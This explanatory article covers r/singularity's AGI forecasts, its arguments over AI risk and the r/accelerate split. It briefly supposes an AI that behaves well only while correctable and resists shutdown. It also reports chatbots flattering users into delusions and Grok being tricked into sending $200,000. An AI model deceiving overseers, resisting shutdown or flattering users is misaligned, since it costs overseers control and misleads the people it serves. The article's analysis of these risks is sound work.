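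The forum has a decade of dated forecasts, but they are free-text comments and no researcher appears to have published a count of them, so there is no reliable figure for the typical AGI date in any given year. Even a careful count would mostly describe the people who chose to reply. Suppose 1,000 members expect AGI within three years and 9,000 expect it later. If one in ten of the first group replies and one in a hundred of the second, the thread gets 100 early dates and 90 late ones. Most of the dates are then early, although nine in ten members expect AGI later.

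In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues ran a proper survey, asking 2,778 published AI researchers for their forecasts and finding that most groups responded at similar rates. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The sampling makes the survey good evidence of what researchers think, but such a large shift in one year makes it a weak guide to when AGI will arrive.

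Forecasts by prominent people online are more like the forum's threads, and jessicata, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, collects and scores them each year. Most of those for 2025 overestimated progress. One person predicted a score of 75 per cent by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, but the best score was 37.2. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which jessicata rated "mostly false". The collection has the same weakness as the threads, since people who expect a dramatic year are more likely to say so in public. Some forecasts were too cautious, including jessicata's own from 2023, which underestimated how well language models would handle a certain kind of word puzzle.

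Whether a forecast was right also depends on what counts as AGI. Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Members who had predicted AGI in 2026 could cite Brockman to claim they were right, but that claim fails if AGI means AI that can do every job. One forecaster in jessicata's collection used that definition when he predicted AGI by the end of 2026.

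In December 2025 members discussed a stricter measure from François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests. He thought version 6 or 7 would be the last benchmark for AI to beat before real AGI. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had just beaten version 3.

The singularity is even harder to date. Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) reject this claim in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. If he and Brockman are both right, the singularity arrived more than a month before the model that may have been AGI, whereas the forum's threads put AGI first. A member had shared a prediction of this kind of disagreement on the first day of 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, forecast in 2023 that AGI would transform society and that people would still be asking whether it was really reasoning.

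## Why do members fight over AI risk, and why did some leave for r/accelerate?

People who fight over AI risk on r/singularity often agree that AI could become far smarter than people. In late April 2024, two posts a few hours apart argued that this was possible even for models trained on human writing. The fears of some members and the hopes of others both depend on that claim. Members disagree about how hard a superintelligence would be to control, what would be lost by waiting, and who would benefit. Some enthusiasts preferred to avoid the argument and gathered on a smaller subreddit called r/accelerate.

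### The case for caution

The fear of AI has the same roots as the hope for it. According to The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, Vinge's ideas deeply influenced Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who started a movement partly to stop AI from destroying humankind.

The argument is about alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the aims people intend. Developers train a model rather than writing out its goals, so they can observe its behavior but can't simply look up its goals. A model that behaves well while people can correct it might behave differently once they can't. If a weak system goes wrong, its developers can switch it off and try again. A system much smarter than they are might prevent that, in which case they couldn't try again after the first serious failure.

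The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a strong version of this case on Lex Fridman's podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks his argument down into its premises. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more, while the AI kept modifying itself.

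Small risks do add up. If the chance of a fatal failure is 1 per cent a year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times). At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is 90 per cent. A low risk this year is therefore not enough unless the risk keeps falling. But no research could meet Yampolskiy's standard, because nobody can guarantee that a complex system will never fail. Someone can reject that standard and still want the yearly risk to be much lower before anyone builds a superintelligence.

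Accelerationists, who want AI developers to go as fast as possible, call people who urge caution "doomers" or "decels". A doomer thinks AI may well cause catastrophe, and "decel", short for "decelerationist", is a hostile word for someone who wants AI slowed or stopped. The second label can mislead, because, as Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* points out, many cautious people want AGI too, but want to be very sure that it leads to utopia rather than annihilation. That is close to the position in r/singularity's sidebar, which calls for "deliberate action" to make the singularity go well.

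### The case for speed

Some accelerationists belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a loose movement that formed on social media. Its supporters want no guardrails or gatekeepers, according to DT Next's *The Automation Race*. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* says they believe people learn only by doing, while the AI safety field prefers to avoid risks in advance.

Their best argument is that delaying AI could lead to preventable deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI-driven medicine could eventually prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths. Clarke, in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, writes that doomers find safety in the status quo, although slowing AI may lead to "more mass graves in the long run".

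Twenty million lives is 0.25% of the eight billion people now alive, so a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. The threshold is lower for anyone who also counts future generations, or who doubts that delaying AI by a year would delay cures by a full year, given how long clinical trials take.

A delay reduces the risk only if researchers use the time to make AI safer, and they may need more advanced models to learn how. An extra year achieves little if alignment is easy, and it only postpones the disaster if Yampolskiy is right that control is impossible. Delay is most valuable if alignment is hard but solvable, so people who disagree about alignment also disagree about delay.

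Accelerationists also argue that a pause would favour less careful developers. If a careful company with a six-month lead stops for a year, a careless rival will end that year six months ahead. This is a good argument against one company pausing alone. It is weaker against a pause that binds everyone, though accelerationists can reasonably doubt that anyone could enforce one.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, gave Fridman a different reason not to worry. He expects defences to improve along with attacks. If an AI tries to manipulate people, their own AI assistants will block it, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. This is more reassuring about scams and propaganda, where people can survive the first attack and learn from it, than about a failure that leaves no time to respond. LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a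 lasting advantage. That is hard to reconcile with the argument about careless rivals, because if nobody can keep a lead for long, a company that pauses can catch up.

### Obedient to whom?

A third group worries more about lost jobs and concentrated ownership than about extinction. Some want to own a share of the machines rather than receive a monthly payment. In spring 2026, the Lurk Report found a joke thread about Anthropic reaching 100 per cent of the world's GDP in 21 months.

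This group thinks solving alignment could make things worse. An AI that does exactly what its owners want would resolve the engineers' fear of losing control of it, but it would be disastrous for everyone else if the owners want to keep the proceeds. One response is to let anyone run powerful models, and DT Next describes an e/acc party called "Keep AI Open". Open access would reduce the owners' control but also make a dangerous model much harder to recall.

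Koçak and colleagues compare Altman's views on jobs with those of the investor Ray Dalio. Both men expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether employment will recover without government action. They also differ in their values, including how much stability is worth giving up for change.

Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI from the podcast, then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones. In 82 per cent of the pairs about extinction, one person couldn't consistently hold both conclusions. The same was true of 37 per cent of the pairs about jobs, perhaps because AI could make society richer and still put many people out of work. The disagreements about extinction were mostly about forecasts and what causes what. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as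 unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

Forum members have the same disagreement as the podcast guests. In spring 2026 they discussed someone on X who had tricked Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, into sending $200,000. Some commenters treated it as a bug that developers had already fixed, some as a warning, and some as a joke. Because the failure was recoverable, it gave no reason for members to change their minds, whether they expected failures to stay recoverable or to get worse.

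### No decels allowed

In a *Church Times* column, *AIs awaken ‘demigods’ (or so they say . . .)*, Brown (2025) writes that people formed r/accelerate so that enthusiasts for AI and transhumanism (the use of technology to overcome the limits of the human body) needn't mix with sceptics. No published account seems to record who created it, when, or whether a particular quarrel prompted it, but it was active by May 2025.

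Its size is also uncertain. Notifier's January 2026 directory lists two forums similar to r/singularity that exclude "decels", but omits their names. The larger had 30,911 members, described itself as "Singularitarian" and "AI Maximalist", and said that "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs" weren't welcome. The smaller had 125 members and also excluded "neutrals". It called itself a pro-AI alternative to r/singularity, r/technology, r/Futurology and r/artificial, which it considered "overpopulated" with people it disapproved of.

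r/accelerate is probably the larger one. By May 2025 its moderators had banned more than 100 people for a single kind of post, which is hard to imagine on a forum with 125 members. If so, it had one member for every 123 on r/singularity. Even that may exaggerate the exodus, because a Reddit user can belong to both.

The difference in moderation is easier to establish, at least on paper. r/singularity's posting rules are about conduct, whereas the larger forum's description is about opinions. A polite, well-informed post in favour of a pause would comply with r/singularity's rules, but its author would be unwelcome on the other forum. These texts don't show how strictly the moderators of either forum apply their rules.

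r/singularity was hardly a haven for AI's critics before the split. In late April 2024 a member posted about a start-up that promised royalties to artists, and asked in the title whether "Luddites" would "stop being mad now". But the Luddites could reply.

### Did growth turn r/singularity against AI?

The complaint behind these forums is that opponents of AI overran the older ones. This is arithmetically plausible, because people who joined r/singularity between 2013 and 2021 make up only about one in thirty of its members. If 80 per cent of them and half of the newcomers were enthusiasts, enthusiasts would now make up about 51 per cent of the forum, even if nobody had changed their mind.

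Evidence that this happened is thin. In the comments that Qi and colleagues collected, r/technology, r/artificial and r/Futurology leaned negative about AI, while r/singularity leaned positive. The 125-member group had complained about all four forums. But the data stop in 2023, before most of the growth.

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, from November 2022 to June 2025. It examined 230,576 posts from 39 AI-related subreddits and found slightly more trust than distrust. It doesn't report a separate figure for r/singularity, and its measure of trust mostly doesn't capture views on AI risk, since someone can rely on ChatGPT for homework and still fear superintelligence. For example, it counted a complaint that GPT-4 had stopped following instructions as distrust, and delight at a ChatGPT study guide for physics as trust.

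The most direct evidence is one LessWrong commenter's impression that r/singularity had become "much more safety-pilled", meaning more persuaded by concerns about safety, than six months earlier. The commenter welcomed this and thought that even accelerationist communities were becoming less accelerationist as they looked at the facts. If so, some of the change came from members changing their minds, and the complaint about newcomers is at least partly wrong.

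Complaints like this are older than Reddit. People on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, used to dread September, when new students arrived and ignored the local customs. In September 1993 the internet provider America Online gave all its customers access, and newcomers kept arriving from then on. Longtime users called this the "Eternal September".

*Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) tested whether sudden growth ruins a forum. The study covered ten subreddits that Reddit made defaults in July 2013 or May 2014. One of them, for news stories that sound like satire, grew from about 240,000 subscribers to over 3 million in a year. Because Reddit's administrators typically chose the defaults, the researchers could be more confident that the growth caused any changes that followed, rather than the reverse. They compared more than 45 million comments from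 the year before the growth, a six-month transition and the year after it.

| What they measured | What happened |
|---|---|
| Average score of a comment | Fell by about 0.35 points in the transition, then rose to 0.3 above its old level |
| Share of comments complaining about quality | Fell by about 0.1 percentage points |
| Similarity of topics to the rest of Reddit | No significant change |
| Spread of comments across posts | Users clustered on a smaller share of posts |

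Scores were also higher in months when moderators deleted an unusually large share of comments. By these measures, the forums coped fairly well with large influxes of new users.

But a forum can pass all these tests even if its members' opinions change. Scores can recover because newcomers upvote each other's comments, even if older members are unhappy. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the two groups. Their measure of complaints picked up words like "shitpost", so it would miss a member grumbling about doomers. And if members went from looking forward to superintelligence to dreading it, they would still be talking about superintelligence, so the forum's topics might hardly change. r/singularity was also never a default, and the researchers warn that niche forums may react differently.

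A better test would compare comments by people active on r/singularity before 2022 with comments by later arrivals, and track each group's attitude to risk over time. Archives of Reddit posts and comments exist, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### Gods and discoveries

404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that in May 2025 r/accelerate's moderators announced they had also been quietly banning members who believed they had "made some sort of incredible discovery or created a god or become a god". The moderators had banned over 100 of these members and had noticed an increase that month.

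The moderator who wrote the announcement blamed chatbots, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for excessive flattery). Companies train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer agreement. A user suggests they have found a hidden pattern in physics, the chatbot praises the insight, and the user comes back with a bolder version. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in late April because it flattered users too much, which may help explain the timing.

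The moderator also guessed that "at least tens of thousands" of people were affected, but that figure has no real basis. Estimating it from 100 bans would require knowing what fraction of the people affected use Reddit and post about it. The banned users may not all have been ill either, since moderators could judge only by their posts, and some may have been joking or playing a role.

The bans show that being in favour of AI wasn't enough to stay on r/accelerate. Its moderators expected extraordinary machines, but they didn't believe that an existing chatbot had woken up as a god. They also objected on safety grounds, so they weren't against all guardrails. In a quotation that Brown reproduces, the moderator called it "unsafe and unacceptable" how readily chatbots tell users that they are demigods.

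### A refuge or an echo chamber?

There is a reasonable case for a forum like r/accelerate. People who want to discuss what to do after AI cures a disease don't want to argue in every thread about whether AI should exist, just as climbers have clubs where nobody has to defend climbing. Critics of AI can make their arguments in plenty of other places, including r/singularity.

Being among like-minded people can also be a relief. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a subreddit for people with AI companions, describes members who hide these relationships from friends and family and are grateful to find others like them. They reassure each other until they feel proud of the relationships instead of ashamed. The researchers call this a feedback loop. The same process could just as easily strengthen a mistaken belief.

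The worst precedent is r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters that moved to its own website. In *Community fission*, Reagle quotes Savvas Zannettou, who helped study the move, as saying that users became "more toxic and more radicalized" afterwards. The comparison is loose, because r/accelerate is still on Reddit and subject to its rules. Reagle also describes The Motte, a discussion group that left Reddit in 2022 and aims, by its own account, to have people test their ideas against others who don't share their biases. So a group can break away without requiring its members to agree. But r/accelerate is more vulnerable to radicalization than The Motte, because its founders wanted to get away from sceptics.

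For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label posts in AI forums as toxic if they were rude or disrespectful enough to make someone want to leave. In four pro-AI forums, 35.6 per cent of posts were toxic, and two thirds of those attacked opponents of AI. In r/singularity and three other general AI forums combined, 4.4 per cent were toxic. The average of those four forums' individual rates was also 4.4 per cent, so r/singularity's own rate could be at most 17.6 per cent, and only if the other three had no toxic posts.

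Zhang and colleagues found a rate of 24.7 per cent in forums where both sides argue, and the differences between pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed forums weren't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people become nastier when they are surrounded by allies. All of these forums are about the conflict over AI. The study doesn't include r/accelerate, whose members may spend most of their time on other things. It also leaves out comments, where much of the arguing happens.

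An echo chamber is more dangerous for discouraging evidence against its members' beliefs than for making them rude. Members of r/accelerate can presumably still correct each other about benchmarks and release dates, and its moderators recognised belief in chatbot gods as a delusion. But rejecting that belief didn't require them to give up any of their own beliefs about AI. Evidence that alignment is harder than they thought would be more difficult to accept, and anyone who posts it on a forum that bans decels risks being taken for one.
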